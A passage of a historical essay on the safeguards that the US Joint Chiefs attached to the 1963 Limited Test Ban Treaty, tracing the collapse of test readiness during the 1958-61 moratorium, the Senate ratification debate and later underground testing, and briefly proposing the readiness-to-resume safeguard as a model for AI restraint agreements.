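# The safeguards attached to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, and readiness to resume as a model for AI restraint agreements

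## The test ban and the failed moratorium before it

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves underground explosions legal and lets any party withdraw on notice. By its fortieth anniversary, 124 states belonged to it, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. France and China refused to sign, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

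The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions, known as Safeguards A, B, C and D: continued underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. Safeguard C is unusual because it required the government to stay able to restart an activity it had just promised to stop. Such a reversal capacity (the people, equipment, plans and legal authority for going back) could also form part of an agreement to restrain AI development, where each side may doubt that the other will keep its word. The American demand for it grew out of a voluntary moratorium on testing that began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961.

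### Why underground tests stayed legal

The original aim was to ban all nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The American "Bravo" test of 1954, one of these, had a yield of fifteen megatons (equivalent to fifteen million tons of TNT) and dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fear of fallout spread around the world, and by 1958 both Washington and Moscow had political reasons to stop testing.

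They disagreed about how to detect violations. In the summer of 1958, a conference of scientific experts in Geneva concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousandth of a megaton) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The dispute was over the remaining underground explosions, because a buried bomb and an earthquake can look much alike on a seismograph. The experts also left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious event warranted an on-site inspection.

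American confidence in even these figures soon faded. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985) describes how seismologists reviewed data from the last American underground shots of 1958 and found the signals weaker than the Geneva experts had assumed, which might raise the detection threshold to as much as 20 kilotons. In January 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, announced a theory that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce only about one three-hundredth of the expected signal. Burr and Montford note that the pessimism about telling bombs from earthquakes was mistaken, but it shaped American policy while it lasted.

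The Americans insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites, and the two sides haggled over how many inspections to allow. Washington first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and came down to 12 in May 1961. By the end of 1962 it regarded eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He regarded inspectors as spies, and he later wrote that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society to outside observers.

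A ban that exempted underground tests avoided the need for inspections, because each state could monitor it from outside the other's territory. Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961. The Soviet Union rejected both proposals. But on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said a limited ban was feasible. When the negotiators met him in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection, which ended the chance of a comprehensive ban. Ten days later they had a text for the limited one.

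The treaty then needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, as the American constitution requires. Opposition from 34 senators could therefore have blocked it, and the Joint Chiefs' testimony would weigh heavily with those who had doubts. As late as April 1963 the Chiefs had argued for an energetic test programme "in all environments", but they came round before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The three years after 1958 did much to shape what they wanted in return for their support.

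### A moratorium without upkeep

On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests. The Soviet Union finished in the first days of November, and after that none of the three tested for nearly three years.

The commitment was weak. Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959 and then let it expire, declaring the United States free to resume testing and promising only to announce it first. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, a Western ally that had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961.

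Eisenhower had also told the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American warheads and helped run the tests, to keep their ability to test. Ogle saw what happened after that instruction as a senior test scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and scientific deputy to the military commanders of the Pacific tests. The government commissioned his history at the suggestion of the man who led its Safeguard C programme. Ogle disliked most of the cuts he recorded, so his descriptions of them call for some skepticism, but his dates and headcounts rest on a large collection of official papers.

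The main American site for large atmospheric tests was the Eniwetok proving ground, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Joint Task Force 7, a military organisation, ran operations there with task groups from the Army, Navy and Air Force and a scientific group, Task Group 7.1, based at Los Alamos. In March 1959, less than five months into the moratorium, the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked whether the Task Force should continue to exist. A study group of three officers recommended cutting its authorised positions by 80 percent. The headquarters would keep 77 people, the Navy 90, the Army 32 and the Air Force 7. The scientific group would keep none, and it closed on 31 August 1959.

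Eniwetok emptied over the same months. The Army had 1,000 people there at the end of 1958, fewer than 400 by the end of July 1959, and 20 by December. The study group's plan set the total for the atoll, including contractors, at 495. It also mothballed the island that had housed the technical staff, shrank the boat pool, removed the aircraft and ended new construction. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to cut contractor staff further, from 450 to 300, which would reduce annual running costs from $8.6 million to about $5 million. On 1 July 1960 it handed the atoll to the Pacific Missile Range, a missile-testing organisation. The official target for readiness time (the interval between an order to resume and the first test) had been twelve months, but early in 1960 the Defense Department dropped that target as no longer justified. Joint Task Force 7 had two officers left by February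 1961. The Pentagon abolished it on 30 June, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Money explains part of this. Eisenhower wanted a smaller federal budget, and the Commission cut its weapons operating funds for fiscal 1960 by about $10 million. A shared forecast did at least as much damage. By April 1959 officials at the Commission, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House had separately concluded that public fear of fallout would rule out atmospheric tests for good, and that any future American test would take place underground or in deep space. They therefore ran down the capability for atmospheric testing. Hardly anyone seems to have asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing first.

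Nevada fared better because people there had other work. The Livermore laboratory dug tunnels for research on detecting underground explosions and for Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosives for engineering jobs such as digging harbours. Los Alamos put its radiochemists and field engineers on tests of nuclear rocket reactors, and an Air Force squadron that had collected samples from mushroom clouds stayed in practice by sampling the reactors' exhaust. Skills with no civilian counterpart declined. The Los Alamos group that measured how fast a bomb's chain reaction grows, a basic diagnostic in weapon tests, split up, and its capability was for some time in serious jeopardy. Los Alamos first asked for deep shafts for underground shots in the spring of 1959 and was still asking in May 1961.

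By then the talks in Geneva were going badly and interest in readiness had revived. General Austin Betts, who directed the Commission's military work, warned that if the preparations became known, the United States might appear not to be negotiating in good faith. He could see no quiet way to drill the shafts that Los Alamos wanted, and managers charged some of the preparatory work to the earthquake-detection programme. That March, Harold Brown, the director of Livermore, had argued for a readiness time of two months rather than six, because six months gave officials an excuse to put off deciding. Norris Bradbury, his counterpart at Los Alamos, saw no reason to rush, since testing was unlikely to stop again soon once it had restarted.

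### September 1961

On 28 August 1961 the American negotiator in Geneva presented two new treaty proposals. The same day the Soviet Union warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia. It announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and set off the first explosion on 1 September. John Foster, who was director of Livermore at the time, wrote in his foreword to Ogle's history that the Soviets fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. He put the largest, which is still the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at 63 megatons, though the figure usually given today is about 50.

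A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it negotiated. The Americans resented this. Kennedy said that if the Russians had fooled them once it was the Russians' fault, but "if they fool us twice, it is our fault".

Some of the surprise was avoidable. The Soviet delegate in Geneva had said in the spring of 1961 that French testing might compel his country to resume, and at the end of July Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that his scientists were pressing him to test a 100-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union had not broken a treaty. For three years American critics of the moratorium had worried mostly about secret explosions, but in early August a panel of scientists advising Kennedy found no evidence of any. The Soviet Union hid its preparations but tested openly, and it gained an advantage because it could start at once while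 the United States could not.

### The slow return

In May 1961 the test organisation estimated how long it would need to resume testing. The estimates show which parts of its testing capability were readily available and which had been lost.

| What the United States would need | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Timing and firing equipment for Nevada | about 4 weeks |
| A few simple or low-yield underground shots in Nevada | 1 to 3 months |
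| Detectors for measuring the chain reaction, once the stock for two shots ran out | up to 130 days |
| A sustained underground series in Nevada | 6 to 12 months |
| Atmospheric tests in Nevada | 6 to 12 months |
| A full atmospheric series overseas | 18 to 24 months |

An earlier estimate, from 1960, allowed 148 days to drill four 1,200-foot shafts and about nine months to buy and build the hoists and surface works for them. At the start of the moratorium, Ogle himself had thought the country could and should be able to resume testing within three or four months of an order. By May 1961, the planners' estimate for a full overseas series was more than four times as long.

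The United States resumed testing faster than planners had estimated. It fired its first underground shot in mid-September 1961, about two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, using sites that the laboratories had maintained for various purposes. Atmospheric tests began in April 1962, between seven and eight months after the Soviet ones. That was less than half the time planners had estimated for a full overseas series, though they had said a limited one would be quicker. Part of the delay was political. Kennedy was reluctant to resume atmospheric testing, and Foster wrote that it faced especially high political obstacles, so the interval doesn't show exactly how long the rebuilding took. Foster described the effort as technically agonizing, operationally painful and very costly. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record according to Kimball and Boese.

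Ogle was not sure that the United States should have kept Eniwetok open, though he had every reason to think so. He believed that Kennedy's government would have used the atoll in 1961 and 1962 if it had been available, but he doubted that the tests would have started any sooner than they did from Christmas Island, the British-held base that replaced it, or that the laboratories would have learned more. He most regretted losing the planning staff of Task Group 7.1, some 60 military officers and men under civilian direction, who would have cost far less to keep than the atoll. Between operations they had asked every experimenter what he needed and turned the answers into a single schedule of ships, aircraft and supplies. When they left in the summer of 1959, nobody else had that job.

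## How the safeguards became the price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), dated the day after Khrushchev received the Western negotiators in Moscow, gave Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara six criteria for judging a ban that exempted underground tests. The United States must not be significantly weakened relative to the Soviet Union by giving up all other tests, or by secret Soviet testing. It must test underground fast enough to keep making progress, and stay ready to test in the atmosphere in case the Soviets resumed testing or the United States wished to leave the treaty. It must be willing to withdraw on reasonable evidence of a violation, and the withdrawal procedure must be simple and quick.

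The Chiefs doubted the treaty would meet their conditions on relative strength and secret testing. They thought the Soviet Union probably knew more than the United States about bombs of 10 to 100 megatons, and about how nuclear explosions affect missiles and missile defences. They also thought it could learn more by cheating, for example with an occasional test of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere. They preferred a limited ban to a comprehensive one. But they still judged it "militarily disadvantageous", though they could not say by how much, and thought only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put it in the national interest.

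The Chiefs soon looked for such considerations. On 27 July their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk to ask for help preparing for the Senate hearings. He attached a list of political questions the Chiefs wanted answered, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

### The statement of 12 August

By the middle of August the Chiefs supported the treaty. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they explained that they had set aside their earlier positions and judged this treaty at this time. They now had four criteria:

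- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important kind of nuclear weapon technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without complications or undue delay, either on reasonable evidence of a violation or because its national interests were in danger.
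- If the treaty fell short on Soviet leads or on cheating, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The allowance for advantages elsewhere turned July's remark about nonmilitary considerations into a formal criterion. Underground testing and readiness for atmospheric tests were no longer on the list, and the Chiefs now raised them as a related matter, "not as a criterion for the treaty itself". This made agreement much easier, because the United States could keep up its own testing and readiness without asking the Soviet Union for anything. If the treaty had failed a criterion, the choice would have been to reject it or renegotiate it, and the text from Moscow was final.

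In the Chiefs' assessment, the treaty's greatest weakness was that it would preserve a Soviet lead. They concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons and that the United States could not overtake it while both sides kept to the treaty. The United States probably led in small tactical weapons, but the Soviets could probably catch up there by testing underground, which the treaty allowed.

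They found this tolerable for several reasons. They had never thought it important to have bombs in the 100-megaton range, and they considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war, counting numbers of weapons and means of delivery as well as technology. They had also grown less worried about cheating, judging that whatever the Soviets learned in secret would be "a relatively minor factor" in the balance of strength, provided that the United States maintained adequate safeguards. They were satisfied with a right to leave on 90 days' notice. They still took seriously the chance that the Soviet Union would abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a full series of atmospheric tests, much as it had ended the moratorium in 1961.

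So by the Chiefs' own account the treaty did not fully meet their criteria. They closed the difference in two ways. Political gains would offset the technological disadvantages, and four safeguards would reduce the disadvantages and risks that remained:

- Safeguard A: comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programmes of underground tests, to increase American knowledge and improve American weapons in every area of military significance.
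- Safeguard B: modern nuclear laboratories, with programmes in theoretical and exploratory work that would attract scientists, retain them and keep them working on nuclear technology.
- Safeguard C: the facilities and resources needed to begin atmospheric tests promptly, whether because the United States deemed them essential to its security or because the Soviet Union had abrogated the treaty or any of its terms.
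- Safeguard D: a better capability, "within feasible and practical limits", to monitor the treaty, detect violations and keep track of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity, capabilities and achievements.

The United States could invoke Safeguard C on its own judgment of what its security required, even without Soviet misconduct. None of the four safeguards specified a number of tests, a budget or a deadline, and their only reference to timing is the word "promptly".

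The political gains were less certain than the safeguards. The Chiefs hoped the treaty would deepen the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. The United States could not achieve any of these alone, and military officers had no special expertise in predicting them.

They worried much less about weapon technology than about "a euphoria in the West" that would wear down its vigilance and its willingness to keep spending on defence. That fear explains much of what they asked for. They wanted stronger monitoring as a precaution against the Soviet Union, but they demanded laboratories, continued tests and readiness at least as much to guard against Washington, where officials had cut the test organisation to almost nothing during the moratorium.

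### The hearings

Taylor presented the four safeguards to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 August, according to Medalia's Congressional Research Service report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). The committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1 and attached no reservations. Time magazine warned then that the result was less decisive than it looked, because several senators in the majority reserved the right to change their minds. The one dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, said he would probably vote for ratification if certain doubts were resolved.

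The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, under John Stennis of Mississippi, was more pessimistic. It concluded that the United States would be unable to learn how very large explosions behave in the atmosphere, and so could hardly judge how useful such bombs were. Stuart Symington of Missouri sat on both bodies and signed both reports. In the Congressional Record (1963), the official transcript of debates, he said the subcommittee's facts were correct as far as he knew, but called its conclusions "overly pessimistic".

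Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, who opposed the treaty, put 36 written questions to Symington, and their exchange is a good guide to the technical dispute. Several questions concerned the 100-megaton bomb. Symington replied that the United States could develop a warhead of 50 to 60 megatons for its B-52 bombers without further tests. It had not done so, mainly because the military had no task that one huge bomb would do better than several smaller ones.

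Thurmond also pressed him on missile defence. The Soviet Union had tested for "blackout", the disruption of radar by a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and Thurmond claimed that the United States had run no comparable test. Harold Brown, who had moved from the Livermore laboratory to direct research at the Pentagon, had testified that the two countries' tests were comparable and that the United States had some data the Soviets might lack. Symington added that the main obstacles to a missile defence, such as reacting fast enough and telling warheads from decoys, had nothing to do with nuclear testing.

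Thurmond had a stronger case on the survival of American missiles. The United States planned to fire only after absorbing an attack, so it needed to find every weakness in its own forces, while an attacker might need to find only one or two. Symington answered that American forces were so numerous and had so many duplicate command systems that one or two flaws were unlikely to be decisive, and that the ban would make it harder for the Soviets to find them. But he admitted he regretted that the United States had not settled more of these "gnawing vulnerability questions" before the treaty. The safeguards could not fully settle them either. Underground tests could supply some of the missing knowledge, but the Chiefs accepted that some of it could come only from tests that the treaty banned.

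Edward Teller, a physicist who had done much to develop the hydrogen bomb, was the treaty's best-known scientific critic. In a Senate debate on file as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that every witness before the committee except Teller believed that the United States had nuclear superiority and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. Teller was less concerned about giant bombs than some senators were. Symington quoted him as doubting that they would give the Russians "a substantial advantage". Teller worried more that the ban would hold back missile defence.

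### Dirksen and the President's letter

Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican minority leader in the Senate, had promised to take a hard look at the treaty. He had received some 40,000 letters, as well as petitions against the treaty with 10,000 names. He went through the Soviet record on treaties back to 1920 and found a long list of violations. But in his Senate speech on 11 September (Congressional Record, 1963), he said his misgivings arose largely because he had not been fully informed "as to what our readiness posture was".

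Officials had already discussed the safeguards in the hearings, but their rank bothered Dirksen. He thought that Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had testified very well, "but suppose the President had other ideas". The Joint Chiefs had only said they hoped the government would do one thing or another. Dirksen called such witnesses, in all kindness, "the second echelon". He had noticed a real weakness in the Chiefs' position. They could make their support conditional on safeguards but could not commit the government to provide them.

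Dirksen first drafted a concurrent resolution, a statement of opinion by both houses of Congress without the force of law, but decided it was the wrong instrument and never introduced it. He then persuaded Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, to go with him to see Kennedy. They met the president for 45 minutes on Monday 9 September, the day the debate opened. Kennedy agreed to write a letter, and Dirksen said the same day that he would vote for the treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. The letter was delivered to Dirksen by hand at half past six the next evening, and he read it to the Senate on Wednesday.

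In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, President Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", four of which restated the Chiefs' safeguards in his own words. He promised that the government would carry forward underground testing "vigorously and diligently", maintain strong weapons laboratories, keep "a posture of readiness" to resume tests in the banned environments, and improve its means of detecting violations as required.

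In the other four assurances, Kennedy promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty and denied that East Germany gained any recognition by signing it. He also said that work on peaceful nuclear explosions would continue, and that the treaty did not limit the President's authority to use nuclear weapons in war. The last assurance was a response to Eisenhower, who had written to Fulbright on 23 August asking for a "reservation" on the subject. Because a reservation has a precise meaning in treaty law, Dirksen checked through an assistant what Eisenhower had meant. He learned that Eisenhower only wanted a firm assurance that the arsenal would be available to defend the country and its allies.

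Kennedy's promise on readiness was vaguer than his promise on underground tests. He promised the equipment, facilities, personnel and funds needed for the tests but mentioned none of these for readiness, although the Chiefs had asked for "facilities and resources". He did declare that the United States retained the right to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty by testing. Dirksen had insisted on that point and told the Senate so with some pride. But in 1961 the United States had been free to resume at once and had not been ready to.

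When Dirksen had finished, Carl Curtis, a Nebraska Republican who opposed the treaty, asked whether Eisenhower had not also intended to stay ready during the moratorium. Dirksen thought so. Curtis asked whether the country had in fact stayed ready. Dirksen answered that readiness was possible if the President and Congress cooperated and the Atomic Energy Commission got the equipment, staff and money it asked for. Curtis replied that "it was tried once and did not work", and Dirksen said, "That does not prove it cannot be done."

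Curtis had the stronger argument, because Dirksen's answer depended on years of cooperation between Congress and the White House, which the letter could not guarantee. Kennedy had given his assurances "in confidence that the Congress will share and support" the policy, tactfully acknowledging that Congress controlled the money.

### Outside the treaty

The treaty text from Moscow contains none of the four safeguards, although senators debated the treaty and the safeguards together. Kennedy had told the Senate in August that "this treaty is the whole agreement". In a message that Time excerpted, he wrote that American negotiators had orders not to make the treaty conditional on any other understanding, and that they had made none.

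The Senate could have added conditions of its own. Senators may attach reservations or understandings to the resolution of ratification they vote on. Reservations change what the country is agreeing to and normally need the other parties' acceptance, while understandings record how the Senate reads the text. On 23 September opponents tried to attach several qualifications. Barry Goldwater of Arizona wanted to delay ratification until the Soviet Union had withdrawn its nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba under United Nations inspection, and he lost by 75 votes to 17. John Tower of Texas wanted the Soviet Union to pay its arrears for United Nations peace operations first, and he lost by 82 to 11. Both counts come from Voteview (1963), a database of votes in Congress.

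The Senate did amend the resolution, which may be one source of the confusion. It added a preamble by Richard Russell of Georgia, which it had agreed to put off until it had dealt with all the reservations, understandings and amendments (U.S. Senate, 1963). The preamble held that any later amendment to the treaty would also need the Senate's consent. It did not address underground tests, laboratories, readiness or monitoring.

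The 1963 safeguards rested on a statement by the President's military advisers and a letter from the President, and gave the Soviet Union no rights or duties. The United States could let all four lapse without breaking the treaty, and a later president could reword them without asking the Senate. Senators have since used stronger forms. Medalia describes a declaration in the resolutions for two testing treaties in 1990 and proposed conditions "binding upon the President" for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The looser form used in 1963 was faster. Dirksen got what he wanted within two days of asking, and nobody had to reopen a treaty that some 90 states had signed.

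### What the safeguards bought

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on the morning of 24 September. Fifty-five Democrats and 25 Republicans voted for it, and 11 Democrats and eight Republicans voted against it. One supporter was absent through illness. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so it passed with 14 to spare.

In the usual account, which Medalia gives, Kennedy's assurances were instrumental in winning over Dirksen, and Dirksen brought the Senate with him. The debate offers some support for this. Vance Hartke of Indiana, for example, cited the President's promises on underground tests and readiness when he announced he would vote for the treaty.

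But the letter probably didn't decide the outcome. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported after the vote that only the size of the majority had ever been in serious doubt. Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, who voted against the treaty after much hesitation, called its approval "a foregone conclusion from the very start". To defeat the treaty, 15 of its supporters would have had to change sides. If all 15 had been Republicans following Dirksen, he would have had to persuade three-fifths of the Republicans who voted for it.

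Dirksen may not have needed much persuading. He announced his vote before he had seen the letter, and several of his reasons had nothing to do with safeguards. The 1960 Republican platform had called for an early agreement to give up atmospheric tests, and he considered a platform a covenant with the voters. He thought that rejecting a treaty with so many signatories would hand Khrushchev a propaganda victory. He also spoke at length about Hiroshima, and said he would not like his tombstone to record that he knew what had happened there but "did not take a first step".

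If the treaty had enough votes without the safeguards, they start to look like an unnecessary concession to people who disliked arms control. Kennedy had promised "a vigorous program of weapons development" to pass a treaty meant to slow the arms race. The most determined opponents, Stennis, Russell, Thurmond, Goldwater and Curtis, still voted no, and so did Long, who had said that he could be satisfied. But some of the promises committed Kennedy only to what he was already doing. He pointed out in the letter that underground testing was under way.

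Both accounts concentrate on September and on the senators, but the more important deal was the one with the Joint Chiefs in August. Medalia observes that the last senator whose vote a bill needs has immense power. With 14 votes to spare, no senator had that power in 1963, but the Chiefs may have come close. In July they had told McNamara that a limited ban would put the country at a military disadvantage. In August they accepted the treaty's risks "if adequate safeguards are established". Dirksen told the Senate that he had to choose between the Soviet record of broken treaties and the advice of the country's military and civilian leaders. "Where do we turn in our difficulty if it is not to General Wheeler?" he asked, naming the Army's member of the Joint Chiefs. If the Chiefs had repeated their July judgment in public, both their advice and the Soviet record would have given Dirksen reason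 to oppose the treaty, and 15 more senators could easily have voted against it, enough to defeat it.

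## Continued underground testing and maintained laboratories

Safeguards A and B were the easiest for Kennedy's government to honour because they required it to continue work that the treaty allowed. The United States conducted 57 underground tests in 1962 and another 43 in 1963, so it already had shafts, drillers and crews. Nobody yet knew how much they could learn from such tests. Medalia calls this a key uncertainty of 1963, and it helps explain why the Chiefs also wanted to be able to resume atmospheric testing.

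### How testing kept the teams together

An underground test employed most of the same specialists as an atmospheric test. Designers at Los Alamos or Livermore predicted how a new device would behave, and engineers built it. Drillers sank a shaft, and a crew lowered the device and a rack of detectors into it, then filled the hole. When the device exploded, the detectors sent their readings up the cables in the tiny fraction of a second before the blast destroyed them. Drillers then bored back down for samples of melted rock, which radiochemists used to work out the yield. The designers compared the results with their predictions and started on the next device.

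The 1958 moratorium had interrupted testing, and the Los Alamos group that measured the chain reaction had split up. In the later 1960s, at about 45 shots a year, such a group always had another shot to prepare for, and new staff could learn from people who had just done the job. Because the government was already testing to develop new weapons, it kept these skills without needing a readiness plan or officials willing to pay for idle equipment.

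Safeguard B covered the laboratories where weapon scientists worked. In practice it was hard to separate from Safeguard A, because these scientists stayed in the job partly for the chance to test their designs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made this connection in the late 1970s, when President Carter was negotiating a ban on all tests. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980), an internal digest of their papers, records a warning from their staff in July 1978 that the Soviet Union might test secretly at yields too small to detect, so that Soviet designers would keep their expertise while American designers lost theirs. In 1979 the Chiefs listed retaining "facilities and skilled personnel" among the reasons for continuing to test.

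They also wrote in 1977 that if testing ever stopped, the laboratories' work would become critical to keeping the deterrent viable, and Safeguard B would need more emphasis. The government acted on that idea after 1992 with stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain warheads without exploding them.

The underground programme did nothing for the ships, aircraft and island bases that atmospheric tests required. Safeguard C had to provide those separately.

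### Tests before and after 1963

The totals below are sums of the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which draws on figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, all before the treaty | 217 | 219 |
| Underground tests to the end of 1963 | 132 | 2 |
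| Underground tests from 1964 | 683 | 494 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) has almost the same totals, and dates the last Soviet test to October 1990 and the last American one to September 1992. Both counts leave out 24 British tests that Britain carried out jointly with the United States in Nevada.

Both countries tested more often after the treaty than they had in the 1950s. The United States averaged 23 or 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet average rose from about 10 to 16 between the same periods. The Soviet Union had little experience with underground testing and built up gradually, from 9 tests in 1964 to 31 in both 1978 and 1979. The American programme peaked at 56 tests in 1968, had fallen to 24 by 1971, and never again reached 30. The Soviet Union tested more than the United States every year from 1976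 to 1984.

The Soviet figures overstate the amount of weapons testing. According to a survey on file at the Federation of American Scientists, 124 of the Soviet explosions, about a quarter of those underground, were for civil engineering and other peaceful purposes. Plowshare, the equivalent American program, accounted for 35 explosions.

The explosions also became much smaller. According to the same survey, all Soviet tests had a combined yield of about 285 megatons, of which 220 came from 1961 and 1962. After 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States each exploded a total of 38 megatons. The average Soviet test in this period yielded less than 80 kilotons, compared with more than a megaton before the treaty.

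People who argued about testing at the time had less accurate counts of the tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945--December 1991* explains that the government kept some contained underground tests secret after the treaty. In 1971, the staff of a Senate subcommittee used official announcements to estimate that the United States had tested about four times as often as the Soviet Union since 1963. Later counts give 314 U.S. tests and 110 Soviet tests between 1964 and 1970, a ratio of slightly less than three to one.

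The Soviet Union stopped testing from August 1985 to February 1987 without asking the United States to sign anything, and the United States carried on testing. The Soviet Union then conducted 23 tests in 1987. Sixteen were at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, its main underground site, compared with 14 there in 1984, according to the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*. The pause therefore did no visible damage to the Soviet ability to test. The number of tests suggests that the site and the crews had stayed in place, though it doesn't show whether the 1987 tests were as good as earlier ones. The American pause from 1958 to 1961 lasted nearly twice as long, and the American organisation for overseas tests had begun to break up within the first year.

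### What underground tests could not replace

Warhead design moved underground more easily than the rest of the work. In a modern thermonuclear weapon, a small fission bomb, called the primary, sets off a more powerful second stage. Designers can test a primary by itself at low yield. The survey at the Federation of American Scientists found that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, a share similar to the American and French shares, and inferred that many or most of these were tests of primaries.

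Weapons effects were harder to study underground. An effects test exposes equipment to a nuclear explosion to find out whether it survives. A warhead in space, for example, might have to withstand X-rays from a defensive missile exploding nearby. Engineers could imitate this by putting warhead parts in a long pipe inside a tunnel, pumping out the air and exploding a small nuclear device at the other end. But they could not reproduce a blast wave passing over a field of missile silos, or the effect of a high-altitude explosion on a working radar. Many of Thurmond's questions in 1963 concerned these problems, some of which the United States could study only through calculation and data from its earlier atmospheric tests.

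Testing underground also limited yield, because the rock above had to contain the explosion. The limit was still high in the early 1970s, when both countries fired tests of several megatons at remote northern sites, the Soviet Union in the Arctic and the United States in Alaska. The largest American test, Cannikin, yielded about five megatons on the island of Amchitka in November 1971. That July, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska and the state's attorney general had testified against it before the Senate's arms control subcommittee. The subcommittee's chairman, Edmund Muskie of Maine, told the Senate that he found their case "most persuasive" (Muskie 1971).

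Cannikin had only about a tenth of the yield of the largest Soviet explosion of 1961, so underground testing could not eliminate the Soviet lead in very high yields. This mattered little because the United States was moving towards missiles that carried several smaller warheads.

### Walske's testimony

Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, made the strongest official claim for the programme. He testified to Muskie's subcommittee on 23 July 1971 about the military effects of a ban on all testing, and later answered further questions in writing. Medalia quotes his assessment of the tests since 1963.

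Walske credited the tests with the Poseidon submarine missile and the land-based Minuteman III, both of which carried several warheads that could strike separate targets. Without the tests, he wrote, the country's missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. He also thought the tests had shown fairly reliably how vulnerable its missiles were during launch and re-entry. He believed they had made an effective missile defence possible, which it most likely would not have been otherwise.

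If Walske was right, underground tests had answered many of the "gnawing vulnerability questions" that Symington regretted in 1963, and had refuted Teller's fear that the treaty would stop work on missile defence. Walske was defending a programme that some of the senators wanted to end, but he was well placed to know what the tests had produced.

His examples are nearly all improvements to weapons. Testing did much less to keep existing weapons reliable. The Defense Department told the subcommittee that it did not explode warheads from the stockpile unless it suspected a fault or needed to prove a repair. It cited only five principal cases since the mid-1950s in which a nuclear test was integral to fixing a warhead. The subcommittee's staff included this in a 1971 report, excerpted in Muskie (1973), a Senate speech in favour of a full ban.

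The country may not have needed the improvements. Poseidon's extra warheads were meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. While the two governments were still negotiating limits on such defences, Poseidon was described in a statement to a Senate committee, printed in the Congressional Record, as a weapon that the United States had deployed because the technology was available. According to the statement, if the talks succeeded, the country would never have needed the weapon and would have saved about $4 billion without it. The talks led to a 1972 treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites with at most 100 missiles each. Muskie argued in 1973 that the treaty removed the case for testing warheads to get through Soviet defences. The treaty also left little use for the American defence that Walske had thought possible.

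Walske could not have counted on that treaty in 1971. His testimony is still good evidence that Safeguards A and B had kept the laboratories able to do difficult new work, as the Chiefs had asked, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States would have been in danger without the results.

### The status reports

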